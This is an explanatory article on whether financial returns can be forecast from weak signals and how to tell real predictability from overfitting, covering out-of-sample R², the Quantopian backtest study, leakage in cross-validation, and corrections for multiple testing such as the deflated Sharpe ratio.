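# Can Financial Returns Be Predicted from Noisy Features, and How Can Real Signal Be Told from Overfitting?

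## What it means to predict a return, and how weak the signal is

The return on an asset is the percentage gain or loss from holding it over some period, dividends included. Predicting a return means forecasting it from information an investor already has, such as a stock's performance over the past year, share prices relative to company earnings, or the level of short-term interest rates. Researchers call each piece of information a feature, or a predictor. They usually forecast the excess return, which is the asset's return minus the return on short-term government bills, because anyone can earn the bill rate without a forecast. Researchers have studied the problem for well over a century, and their methods now range from regressions on a single feature to neural networks with thousands of parameters.

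The efficient-markets hypothesis holds that public information gets into prices so fast that little room remains for systematic short-run forecasting. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) traces the idea to papers by Paul Samuelson in 1965 and Eugene Fama in 1970. Suppose a feature reliably showed on Monday that a stock would rise 5 per cent on Tuesday. Traders who knew this would compete to buy on Monday, which would raise Monday's price and shrink Tuesday's gain until it no longer covered the cost and risk of the trade. Most of Tuesday's remaining movement would be a response to Tuesday's news, which nobody has on Monday.

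This is a good reason to expect the forecastable part of returns to be small, but it doesn't imply that returns are completely unpredictable. Investors want a reward for holding risky assets, and they may want a bigger one in a recession than in a boom, so part of the return could be forecastable even if every trader were perfectly informed. Trading costs also leave room for some predictability.

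### Signal and noise

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, write the excess return over the next month as a sum of two parts:

$$r_{t+1} = E_t(r_{t+1}) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $E_t(r_{t+1})$ is the return that an ideal forecaster would expect at time $t$, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is everything else, mostly news that has not happened yet. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the predictable part divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. The R² of the ideal forecast is the variance of the predictable part divided by the *total* variance, so the two are nearly equal when both are tiny.

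*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) reports that the best machine-learning models achieve an R² of only 1 to 2 per cent for monthly market returns. If a stock index's monthly return has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, an R² of 1 per cent means that the ideal forecast has a standard deviation of 0.45 points, a tenth as large. In any given month the forecast looks useless, even if it is exactly right about the expected return. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that "there is very little persistent signal to fit".

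### Scoring a forecast

A model can always describe the past it was built on. So researchers separate in-sample data, which they used to fit or choose the model, from out-of-sample data, which played no part in either. The usual score on the second kind is the out-of-sample R²:

$$R^2_{OOS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - b_t)^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared errors of the forecast $\hat r_t$, and the denominator is the same sum for a simple benchmark $b_t$. A score of 0.01 means that the model's squared error was 1 per cent lower than the benchmark's. A negative score means that the benchmark did better.

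Two benchmarks are common, and the choice between them can greatly change the result. One is a forecast of zero every month, and the other is the historical average, meaning the mean of all returns up to the month before. The historical average is a sensible benchmark for the stock market as a whole, since stocks have beaten bills over the long run. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, use it with data going back to 1871. It is a poor benchmark for single stocks, because one company's past average is mostly noise. Gu and colleagues report that a simple regression on three features scores 0.16 per cent a month against zero. The same forecasts score 3.74 per cent against each stock's historical average, because that benchmark is less accurate than zero.

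Another mistake is to forecast the price when the return is what matters. Tomorrow's index level is nearly always close to today's, so a model that predicts tomorrow's close will equal today's will seem accurate on a chart. Sitaula and Opitz treat this copying rule as the minimum that a price forecaster must beat. They describe studies that avoid a fair comparison by leaving the rule out, smoothing the test data before scoring against it, or reporting only the best of many training runs. They say that together these practices can make a forecast no better than the copying rule appear to cut the error by 30 to 40 per cent.

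A worthless feature has an expected out-of-sample R² below zero, because the regression has to estimate a slope and the historical average doesn't. Campbell and Thompson mention this in a note, crediting Clark and West, and add that an R² of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence in favour of predictability.

### Why one per cent is worth money

The standard measure of a strategy's quality is the Sharpe ratio, its average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. If returns are independent from month to month, the yearly Sharpe ratio is the monthly one times the square root of 12.

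Campbell and Thompson work out what a small R² is worth to an investor with mean-variance preferences, i.e. one who likes a high average return and dislikes variance, with a coefficient $\gamma$ for the strength of the dislike. This investor splits money between stocks and bills. The best share to hold in stocks is the expected excess return divided by $\gamma$ times the variance. Without any feature to go on, the share never changes, and the portfolio earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the market's Sharpe ratio per period. An investor who observes the predictable part holds more stocks when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low, and earns

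$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

Profit depends on R² because profit is position times return, and the position now moves with the forecast. The better the forecast, the more often the investor holds a large position in a month with a high return.

So R² should be judged against S². A market with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a monthly ratio of 0.144, so S² is about 0.021. A monthly R² of 1 per cent raises the expression to about 0.031. Although the forecast leaves 99 per cent of the variance unexplained, it increases the average excess return by about half.

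Campbell and Thompson apply this calculation to real data. Stocks since 1871 had a squared monthly Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 per cent. One of their features, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price, had an out-of-sample R² of 0.43 per cent. Dividing the R² by the squared Sharpe ratio gives a 36 per cent increase in portfolio return, or about 1.7 percentage points a year for an investor with $\gamma = 3$.

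Part of the higher return comes from taking more risk. The investor who times the market holds bigger positions on average, so the portfolio's variance also rises by about half. In the example, the yearly Sharpe ratio goes from 0.5 to roughly 0.6, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one than the rise of about half in return. Campbell and Thompson also leave out trading costs.

The same formula can show when a claimed R² is implausibly high. A monthly R² of 10 per cent on the same market would imply a yearly Sharpe ratio above 1, just from moving in and out of an index. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with a large R² "too profitable to believe". They accept a larger R² over longer periods, because the squared Sharpe ratio grows with the length of the period. For yearly returns, their S² is 11.8 per cent and the R² of the same earnings feature is 7.9 per cent.

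### Why one per cent is hard to see

An R² of 1 per cent means a correlation of 0.1 between forecast and outcome. Researchers usually test whether a correlation is real with its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, and by convention they want a value of at least 2. For a small correlation, the t-statistic is about the correlation times the square root of the number of observations, $T$. Setting $0.1 \times \sqrt{T} = 2$ gives $T = 400$, so the test needs 400 months of data, or about 33 years.

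Even with 400 months of data, a genuine 1 per cent signal falls short of a t-statistic of 2 about half the time, because the t-statistic varies by about 1 in either direction from sample to sample. Weaker signals need longer samples, and the earnings feature, at 0.43 per cent, needs about 930 months, or 78 years, for the same chance of reaching 2.

Out-of-sample tests don't get around this, since they use even fewer months. If the true R² is 1 per cent, a forecaster who knows the true expected return every month still has roughly a 30 per cent chance of scoring worse over ten years than someone who always predicts the long-run mean, because most of the variation in those 120 monthly returns comes from unpredictable news. *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of the Campbell and Thompson work, warns in its abstract that even a genuine predictor with a stable slope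 is quite likely to do badly out of sample for an extended period. A decade of good or bad results is therefore weak evidence about whether a predictor works.

### Many small bets

One way out is to forecast many things at once. In 1989 Richard Grinold proposed what he called the fundamental law of active management, which Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states as

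$$IR = IC \times \sqrt{BR}$$

IR is the information ratio, a relative of the Sharpe ratio that measures performance against a benchmark portfolio. IC is the information coefficient, which measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. BR is breadth, the number of independent bets.

Suppose an investor forecasts single stocks with a skill of 0.02, an R² of 0.04 per cent. With one stock, the investor would need 10,000 months of data for that signal to reach a t-statistic of 2. With 500 independent stocks a month, twenty months would be enough, because the fundamental law of active management gives a monthly information ratio of 0.02 × √500 ≈ 0.45, or about 1.5 a year. This is why so much research on predictability ranks thousands of stocks against each other instead of forecasting the market.

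Bets on different stocks are not independent, because stocks move together. If the payoffs of 500 equal-sized bets have a correlation of just 0.1 with each other, they diversify only as well as about 10 independent bets, and adding another 5,000 barely changes that. An investor can recover some of the lost diversification by hedging whatever the bets have in common. But Menchero writes that many practitioners count every stock in the portfolio as an independent bet, which usually makes the projected ratio too high. He also describes a 2015 model by Ding and Martin in which skill varies from month to month. In that model, the ratio cannot exceed average skill divided by the standard deviation of skill, no matter how many stocks the investor adds. With an average skill of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.2 a month, or about 0.7 a year.

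A more basic objection is that the law takes forecasts as given, but in practice someone has to estimate them. *Estimation Error and the 'Fundamental Law of Active Management'* (2019) argues from simulations that portfolio designs built on the law are often "unreliable and self-defeating".

### Overfitting and shrinkage

Most of the damage to forecasts comes from estimation error. Suppose the true relation between a return $r$ and one standardised feature $x$ (rescaled to mean zero and variance one) is $r = \beta x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Ordinary regression picks the slope that minimises squared error in the training data. This estimate equals the true slope plus an error with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/T$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise and $T$ is the number of training months.

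Now put in numbers. Let the noise variance be 1, and let the true slope be a random draw with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\beta^2 = 0.01$, so that the feature explains about 1 per cent of returns on average. With 120 months of data, the variance of the estimation error is 1/120, or 0.0083, which is nearly as large as the signal. The average results are:

| Forecast | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Regression slope, scored on its own training data | 1.8% |
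| True slope, scored on new data | 1.0% |
| Regression slope, scored on new data | 0.17% |

The drop from 1.8 to 0.17 is overfitting. The regression fitted chance patterns in those ten years along with the real relation, and the chance patterns don't recur. This happens even with a single feature that has real signal and was chosen in advance. Every extra feature adds another 0.0083 of error whether or not it contains any signal, and picking the best of many strategies adds a further bias. Gu and colleagues ran an ordinary regression on 920 features, with nearly 30,000 stocks over 60 years, and got a monthly out-of-sample R² of −3.46 per cent, far worse than the three-feature regression. The large number of stocks helped less than one might hope because stocks move together. For this reason, Gu and colleagues compare the number of features with the number of months, which is much smaller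 than the number of stock-months.

Gu and colleagues split a forecast's error into noise that no model can remove, approximation error from using too simple a model, and estimation error from fitting the model to limited data. A more flexible model lowers approximation error but raises estimation error, which is known as the bias-variance trade-off. When the signal is weak, this trade-off strongly favors simpler models, and using a model known to be wrong can improve forecasts. Campbell and Thompson found this when they applied restrictions from economic theory, and concluded that "even false theoretical restrictions can be helpful in forecasting" if they cut variance more than they add bias.

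Ridge regression makes the trade explicit. It minimises squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\beta^2$ on the size of the slope. With one standardised feature, the result is the ordinary slope multiplied by $T/(T+\lambda)$, so ridge pulls the estimate part of the way to zero. The best multiplier is

$$\frac{T\sigma_\beta^2}{T\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

which for the numbers above is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. In other words, the forecaster should run the regression and then throw away almost half of the answer. The forecasts are now too timid on purpose, which is the bias. In exchange the average out-of-sample R² rises from 0.17 to 0.54 per cent, more than three times as much from the same data. With only 12 months of data the best multiplier would be about 0.11, and with a thousand months about 0.91.

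Chen and colleagues derive the best ridge penalty for any number of features, and show that in their setting no other method, linear or otherwise, can beat ridge with that penalty. They assume that the slopes are random draws around zero and that the forecaster knows how large the slopes typically are. In practice nobody knows this, so researchers try several penalties on a stretch of validation data and keep the one that works best. Researchers also fit models with more parameters than observations, and they disagree about how well the ordinary intuition about complexity holds for such models.

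### Drift

More data would reduce estimation error, but new financial data arrive only as time passes, and old data may describe a market that no longer exists. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) list some reasons in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*. The reward for risk changes over the business cycle, policy regimes change, and returns to known predictors decline once the predictors are widely known. The competition argument therefore also applies to predictors that researchers themselves discover.

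The 400-month calculation is therefore optimistic, because it assumed that the relation stayed the same for 33 years. A flexible model needs a long history to keep its estimation error down, but a long history includes outdated conditions. Capponi and colleagues show that a simple model fitted to a short recent window can therefore beat a complex one fitted to all the data. They tested a procedure for choosing the model and window together, using 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. In the 1990 recession, its out-of-sample R², measured against a forecast of zero, was 2.7 per cent. The shortest fixed window had an R² of 0.9 per cent, and the medium and long windows had negative values. Over the whole period the gain was smaller, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33 against 0.30 for the best fixed window.

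### Keeping the future out of the test

Everything above depends on the test data being truly out of sample, which is harder to ensure in finance than in most fields. The standard test in machine learning is random cross-validation, in which the researcher shuffles the observations, splits them into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates. This works for independent observations but often fails for returns, because their targets can overlap. If the target is the return over the next 20 days, Monday's target and Tuesday's share 19 of their 20 days. If shuffling puts Monday in the test set and Tuesday in the training set, the model has been trained on most of the return it is tested on.

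*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) shows how badly validation can overstate predictability. Li generated 3,000 periods of purely random returns, built features from past returns only, and forecast the next 20 periods by looking up the most similar training observation. The true correlation between forecast and outcome is zero, but shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave an estimate of 0.32, which would be exceptionally high for return forecasts.

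A walk-forward test avoids the problem by using only data that would have been available at the time of each forecast. The researcher fits the model on data up to some date, forecasts the next period, then moves the date forward and repeats. With 20-day targets, the researcher must also leave a 20-day gap before each test period, because the last training targets would otherwise not be known yet. On Li's random data, the walk-forward test gave 0.017, about one standard error from zero.

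Five-fold cross-validation *without* shuffling, on five unbroken blocks of time, reported only 0.004, even though it trained on just as much future data. The harm comes from training on observations close in time to the test observations, and with unbroken blocks only those near the edges have such close neighbours in the training set. To reduce this problem, practitioners delete training observations whose targets overlap the test block ("purging") and leave a further gap after it (an "embargo"). But no gap fixes drift, because a model trained on 2010 to 2020 has already seen the conditions that followed a test in 2009. Only something like walk-forward addresses the question Li thinks an investor should ask, "could you have made that money at the time".

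Walk-forward testing also has drawbacks. Li proves that when training data always come before test data, the smallest training set and the tested portion can't add up to more than the whole sample. If 80 per cent of the history is used for testing, the first model can be trained on at most 20 per cent, and because the signal is so weak, that model will be poor. The results are therefore somewhat pessimistic, and they favour simple models over complex ones. How much a random split leaks also depends on the data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, found that random and walk-forward tests agreed on exchange-rate data.

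Putting the data in the right order doesn't guarantee a clean test either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, kept a walk-forward split on US and Chinese stocks and introduced one mistake at a time. One mistake was to compute rolling features over a window centred on the decision date, which therefore included a few days of future data. That alone added between 17 and 22 to the yearly Sharpe ratio of a ridge model, which was between 0.68 and 0.93 without the mistake. Rescaling the features with statistics from the full sample, which also uses future data, changed the ridge model's ratio by 0.00.

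## Picking the best of many trading rules: 888 strategies on Quantopian

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write a trading strategy as a computer program and backtest it on past prices. The company planned to run a hedge fund on its users' best strategies. By 2016 it had more than 70,000 users, and it advertised that they had simulated 6.5 million years of trading. It also had data on how the same programs performed on prices from after users finished writing them, which researchers seldom get to see.

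*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these strategies with their later performance, using at least six months of later data for each. All four authors worked for Quantopian. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. That is a correlation of at most 0.16, so strategies whose backtests were one standard deviation above average later performed, on average, less than a sixth of a standard deviation above average.

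Volatility, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) and whether the strategy hedged its positions were better predictors. This is plausible, because every day's return gives information about the size of a strategy's swings, while its average return takes years to estimate accurately. The team also trained machine-learning models on many backtest features. These reached an R² of 0.17 on held-out data, and a portfolio built from their predictions did significantly better than one built from the highest backtest Sharpe ratios. But if the held-out strategies traded in the same months as the others, the models may partly have learned which kinds of strategy suited those months.

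The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtested performance, as we would expect from overfitting. This is only a correlation, since users chose how much to test, but the explanations that follow make a causal link easy to believe.

The winner of Quantopian's first contest explained his method on the company's forum. He searched the web for lists of stocks that had done well during the backtest period, put them in his strategy, and tuned one parameter to make the drawdown small. The strategy did very well in the one month of new data that the contest required, but performed very poorly afterward.

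### What six months of new data can show

A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from $T$ years of returns has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. For six months that is 1.4, larger than almost any true Sharpe ratio. Over six months, a strategy with an excellent true ratio of 1 has a 24 per cent chance of a negative result, and a worthless strategy has the same chance of a result above 1. Wiecki called the six-month minimum "rather arbitrary".

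This matters for how to read the 2.5 per cent. Suppose that nobody had overfitted anything, that the backtests were four years long, and that the true Sharpe ratios varied across strategies with a standard deviation of 0.4 (a variance of 0.16). The variance of the noise would be 0.25 in the backtests and 2 in the six months after. The expected R² between the two would be

$$\frac{0.16^2}{(0.16+0.25)(0.16+2)} \approx 0.03$$

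So even backtests free of overfitting, run on strategies that really did differ, could have explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in later performance. With a full year of later data, the figure would be about 5 per cent. The low R² is therefore weaker evidence of overfitting than it first seems, and weaker than the link with the number of backtests. It does show that an investor could not have picked good strategies by sorting on the backtest Sharpe ratio.

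### How good the best worthless strategy looks

Suppose someone tries $N$ strategies that are all worthless, with true Sharpe ratios of zero and independent returns. Each strategy's t-statistic is then a random draw from the standard normal distribution. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that such a draw falls below $x$. On average, one strategy in $N$ will clear the height

$$a = \Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

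For $N = 100$ this is 2.33. The number of strategies above a given height falls off roughly exponentially from there. Let $b$ be the extra height at which the average number drops from 1 to $1/e$. Then about $e^{-g}$ strategies clear the height $a + gb$, and the chance that none does is about $\exp(-e^{-g})$. That is also the chance that the best strategy scores below $a + gb$. The average value of $g$ under this formula, which defines the Gumbel distribution, is Euler's constant, $\gamma \approx 0.577$. So the best strategy has an average t-statistic of

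$$K(N) = a + \gamma b, \qquad \text{where } b = \Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right) - a$$

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, made this the basis of their argument about backtests. Dividing $K(N)$ by the square root of the number of years turns it into a yearly Sharpe ratio:

| Worthless strategies tried | K(N) | Best yearly Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Best yearly Sharpe ratio, 10 years of data |
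|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

The best of 100 worthless strategies tested on five years of data looks twice as good as the stock market by luck alone. The first ten tries raise the best result by 1.57 standard errors, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 tries raises it by only 0.6.

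Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, built an online tool that lets people watch this happen. It generates random daily prices, then searches for the best rule that buys (or sells short) on a certain day of the month, holds for a certain number of days, and gets out early if the loss reaches a limit. The settings used for half of their runs gave 55,000 combinations. Over 400 runs, the winning rules' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 on the data used to choose them and on zero on fresh random data. If the 55,000 rules had been independent, the best would have had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 over ten years. The actual figure is lower because most of the rules are near-copies of each other, e.g. holding for 14 days instead of 15.

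They also tell the story of a financial adviser who sends out 10,240 letters, half predicting that a stock will rise and half that it will fall. The next month, the adviser writes only to the people who got the correct prediction, and again splits them in half. After ten rounds, ten people have received ten correct predictions. They would be impressed, because they don't know about the other letters.

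Later data stop being an unbiased test once someone uses them to choose a strategy, so Quantopian could not avoid overfitting by ignoring backtests and choosing on the later data alone, as one forum user suggested. The best of 888 worthless and independent strategies would show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 4.6 over six months. The figure would be lower for Quantopian's 888 because many of them probably held similar stocks, but six months is still far too short a record for picking a winner out of hundreds.

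Wiecki instead advised users to set aside the most recent six months, run the finished strategy on them once, and discard the idea if it failed. This is sound for one idea, but a user who tests twenty worthless ideas this way will on average see about five with an annualized Sharpe ratio above 1.

### Combining signals makes it worse

Many strategies rank stocks on several features together, such as profitability, earnings growth and debt. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, showed that combining features can produce a false result in a second way, even if the researcher reports every feature tried.

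Choosing each feature's sign after seeing its returns biases the backtest, even if no feature is discarded. A researcher who finds that stocks with high values of a feature did badly will bet on low values instead, so every feature has a positive backtest by construction. With its sign flipped where necessary, a worthless feature has an average t-statistic of 0.8. If the features are uncorrelated, an equal mix of $n$ of them has the same average return as one feature but a standard deviation smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so its t-statistic is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$. Ten worthless features give a t-statistic of about 2.5.

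Novy-Marx tested this on real US stock returns from July 1993 to the end of 2014, assigning random numbers to stocks as features and repeating the test 10,000 times. Combining two random features with t-statistics of 1.5 each was enough to produce a result that looked significant, as was combining five with t-statistics of 1.

Throwing away the weak features compounds the bias. When Novy-Marx combined the best three of six random features, more than half of the combinations had a t-statistic above 2. With the best three of 20, a researcher would need a t-statistic of almost 5 for significance at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 2 for a single feature chosen in advance. His rule of thumb is that using the best $k$ of $n$ features is almost as bad as picking the single best of $n^k$, so using the best three of 20 is like picking the best one of 8,000. Giving more weight to the features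 with better backtests raises the threshold further.

Combining features is still a good idea if each has real signal, because the diversification is then real too. The bias comes from judging the combination by its backtest. Novy-Marx says to test each feature on its own merits and not to "believe in a combination of signals simply because they backtest well together."

### Testing the winner against the search

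The remedies below all need the returns of the strategies that were not picked, or at least some summary of them. The same example serves to compare them all. A researcher has tried 100 strategies on five years of daily data, and the best one has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5, which is a t-statistic of about 3.4. A strategy chosen in advance would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of scoring this high by luck.

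White's Reality Check, which the econometrician Halbert White published in 2000, estimates how often the best of these 100 strategies would look this good if none of them had any value. The researcher first takes each strategy's daily returns over a benchmark and subtracts their average, so that every strategy averages exactly zero. A computer then builds an artificial history by drawing blocks of days at random, with replacement, using the same days for all 100 strategies. It records the best score in that history and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best score beats the real best score.

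If the 100 strategies are independent, the p-value in the example is about 4 per cent, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold. If they are copies of each other, it will be much closer to 1 in 2,500. The method handles both cases without a formula for the correlation between strategies, because resampling whole days preserves it. The method assumes that the past five years are representative of a stable process, and that the table of returns includes every strategy the researcher tried. In 2005 Peter Hansen published a refinement that prevents a large number of very poor strategies from masking a good one.

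The deflated Sharpe ratio needs less data. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of trials and also for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. The hurdle is the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would reach,

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,K(N)$$

where $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The statistic is then

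$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\widehat{SR}+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\widehat{SR}$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day in the example), $T$ is the number of periods, $\gamma_3$ is the skewness of the returns and $\gamma_4$ is their kurtosis. Kurtosis is large when extreme days are common. The denominator penalises strategies that earn small steady gains and occasionally crash, because a few calm years make them look safer than they are.

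If returns in the example are normal and the spread across trials is just noise, the hurdle is an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.13 and the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.79. A researcher who wants 0.95 would reject the strategy, although it passed the Reality Check on the same data, because the formula gives the confidence that the *true* Sharpe ratio exceeds 1.13, a much harder standard than exceeding zero. With 100 independent worthless strategies, the best one would reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 only about once in 700 searches. The test is therefore very strict about false discoveries, and it will discard many strategies that have some value. The hurdle can also be too high if the 100 strategies truly differ in quality, because the variance $V$ then contains those differences as well as the noise, so including some good strategies in the search raises the hurdle.

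### Testing the selection itself

The probability of backtest overfitting is about the act of choosing. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define it as the probability that the strategy which was best in-sample ranks below the median of all the strategies out of sample. They estimate it like this:

1. Put the returns of all the strategies in a table, with one column per strategy and one row per period, and cut the rows into an even number of blocks, say 16.
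2. Choose 8 of the 16 blocks. Find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on those blocks.
3. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining 8 blocks.
4. Repeat for every possible choice of 8 blocks out of 16, of which there are 12,870.
5. Count the share of choices in which the winner landed in the bottom half.

If all the strategies are worthless and independent, the winner's later rank is random, so the share should average about 50 per cent. A low share means strategies that do well in one half of the data tend to do well in the other.

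Bailey and colleagues offer this as a replacement for the hold-out, the common practice of setting some data aside for a final test. Their objections to the hold-out apply to much published research. The data are often public, so the researcher has probably seen them, and any experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in the period. As a rule of thumb, a hold-out needs a history of at least 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. If the researcher holds out the end of the sample, the model can't learn from the most recent and relevant data. A hold-out test also doesn't adjust for the number of configurations the researcher tried.

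But splitting the data into blocks, like other cross-validation, often tests a choice made on later data against earlier data, so drift can make the results misleading. The probability of overfitting also depends only on how the strategies rank, so it would be about 50 per cent for 100 strategies that all have a true Sharpe ratio of 1, even though any of them is worth owning. It could be near zero for 100 strategies that all lose money, if some reliably lose more than others.

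### Estimating what the winner is worth

Investors usually want an estimate of how good a strategy is more than a yes-or-no answer about whether it works. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) compares ways to estimate the true Sharpe ratio of a strategy chosen because its observed Sharpe ratio was the highest.

Subtracting the expected maximum of the noise from the winner's Sharpe ratio gives 1.5 − 1.13 = 0.37 in the example. This correction is right if all the strategies have the same true Sharpe ratio. If they don't, part of the winner's lead is real, and the correction subtracts too much.

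Pav recommends an old method instead, the James-Stein estimator, which pulls the winner towards the average of all the strategies:

$$\widehat{SR}_{JS} = \overline{SR} + s\,(\widehat{SR}_{best} - \overline{SR}), \qquad s = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{(N-2)/T}{\sum_i (\widehat{SR}_i - \overline{SR})^2}\right)$$

The numerator in $s$ is roughly the total squared spread that noise alone would produce, and the denominator is the spread that the researcher actually saw. Suppose the 100 strategies have an average yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3. Noise over five years has a variance of 0.2, so about two thirds of the spread is noise, $s$ is about 0.34, and the estimate for the winner is 0.1 + 0.34 × 1.4 ≈ 0.58. If the variance had been only 0.2, the estimate would have fallen to the average, 0.1, whatever the winner's backtest looked like. The same backtest can therefore mean quite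 different things depending on the company it came from. (Researchers have applied related shrinkage methods, known as empirical Bayes, to much larger sets of strategies.)

Pav also simulated the problem a firm like Quantopian faces when many teams each submit only the best result from their own search. The searches differed in size and in the quality of the ideas tested. Across 60,000 simulated searches with independent strategies, the rank correlation between the submitted Sharpe ratio and the true one was 0.21, or 0.76 with the James-Stein correction. The correction needs only summary figures from each team: the number of strategies, the length of the data, the best Sharpe ratio, and the average and variance of all the Sharpe ratios.

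When the correlation between strategies is above about 0.75, the raw maximum does better than James-Stein, because the strategies share most of their luck and the best-looking one probably is the best. If someone knew that there were a few good strategies among many bad ones, Pav would suggest a different, more complicated estimator. Pav also finds it hard to take the results as conclusive, since the simulations cover only a handful of set-ups.

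### Running the whole process on data with nothing in it

All of these methods take a table of strategy returns as given, so if a programming error let future data into the features, none of them will catch it. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) proposes testing the research process itself. The researcher runs the complete program, from raw data through feature building, tuning and selection to trades, many times on artificial prices that contain no predictability. If the process still earns significant walk-forward profits on these prices, it is broken, regardless of its results on real data.

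He uses five kinds of artificial market. In the simplest, returns are random noise. Two others have calm and volatile periods but no predictable direction. One of these switches abruptly between the two, while in the other volatility builds and fades. In the fourth, a common factor moves returns. The fifth imitates the way recorded prices bounce between what buyers offer and what sellers ask.

In one set of simulations, the process picks the best of many independent random features. With 25, 100 and 200 candidates, the chosen feature's in-sample t-statistic averaged about 2.3, 2.8 and 3.0 in every kind of market simulated. These averages are a little higher than $K(N)$ because the process can also bet against a feature, which doubles the number of chances. The chosen feature's walk-forward statistic stayed near 0.8 in every case, which is the average absolute value of a standard normal draw.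 So a larger search inflates the backtest but does not change the walk-forward result, provided the researcher looks at the walk-forward data only once.

With the bouncing prices, by contrast, a simple rule that bet on reversals had a walk-forward statistic of almost 11 and passed the significance threshold in every run. The reversals exist in the recorded prices, but a trader would have to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one, so nobody can collect the profit. Neither walk-forward testing nor a correction for the number of trials would have revealed this problem.

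Strategies tested on real data don't always fail. Nikolopoulos fitted a ridge regression to 25 portfolios of US stocks, formed by company size and the ratio of book value to market price, and traded it from 1991 to 2025. The strategy had a t-statistic of 3.2, or 2.7 after adjusting its return for exposure to the market, small companies and cheap companies. A deep-learning model that predicted the direction of the S&P 500 did fail, because after 2015 it beat holding the index by only 0.39 per cent a year, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.93).

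Tests this strict also miss weak but real signals. Nikolopoulos planted one in which a daily move of more than one standard deviation carries over slightly into the next day, with a coefficient of 0.05. It explains about 0.2 per cent of the variance of daily returns, enough in principle for a yearly Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.7. His procedure detected it in only 16 per cent of runs, using ten years of data with the last four kept for the walk-forward test. When the effect occurred only after moves of three standard deviations, the detection rate was 4.8 per cent, no better than the false alarm rate.

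Nobody can rerun the whole research process, either, because the program starts after a person has decided which features to build. That person has read about real markets and knows which ideas worked in them. This knowledge is useless on artificial prices, so the test can't show how much it inflated the results on real ones.

### Counting trials that resemble each other

If 100 strategies are near-copies, the researcher hasn't really tried 100 things. The effective number of trials is the number of independent strategies that would give the same selection bias. Nikolopoulos estimates it from the correlations $\rho_{ij}$ between the strategies' results:

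$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

The sum runs over all pairs, including each strategy with itself. For independent strategies it equals $N$, so $N_{\text{eff}} = N$. For 500 strategies in 50 independent groups of ten identical ones, it equals 50 × 10² = 5,000, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ = 250,000/5,000 = 50, the number of distinct strategies. In simulations of this kind, putting $N_{\text{eff}}$ into the expected-maximum formula predicted the winner's score to within about 4 per cent.

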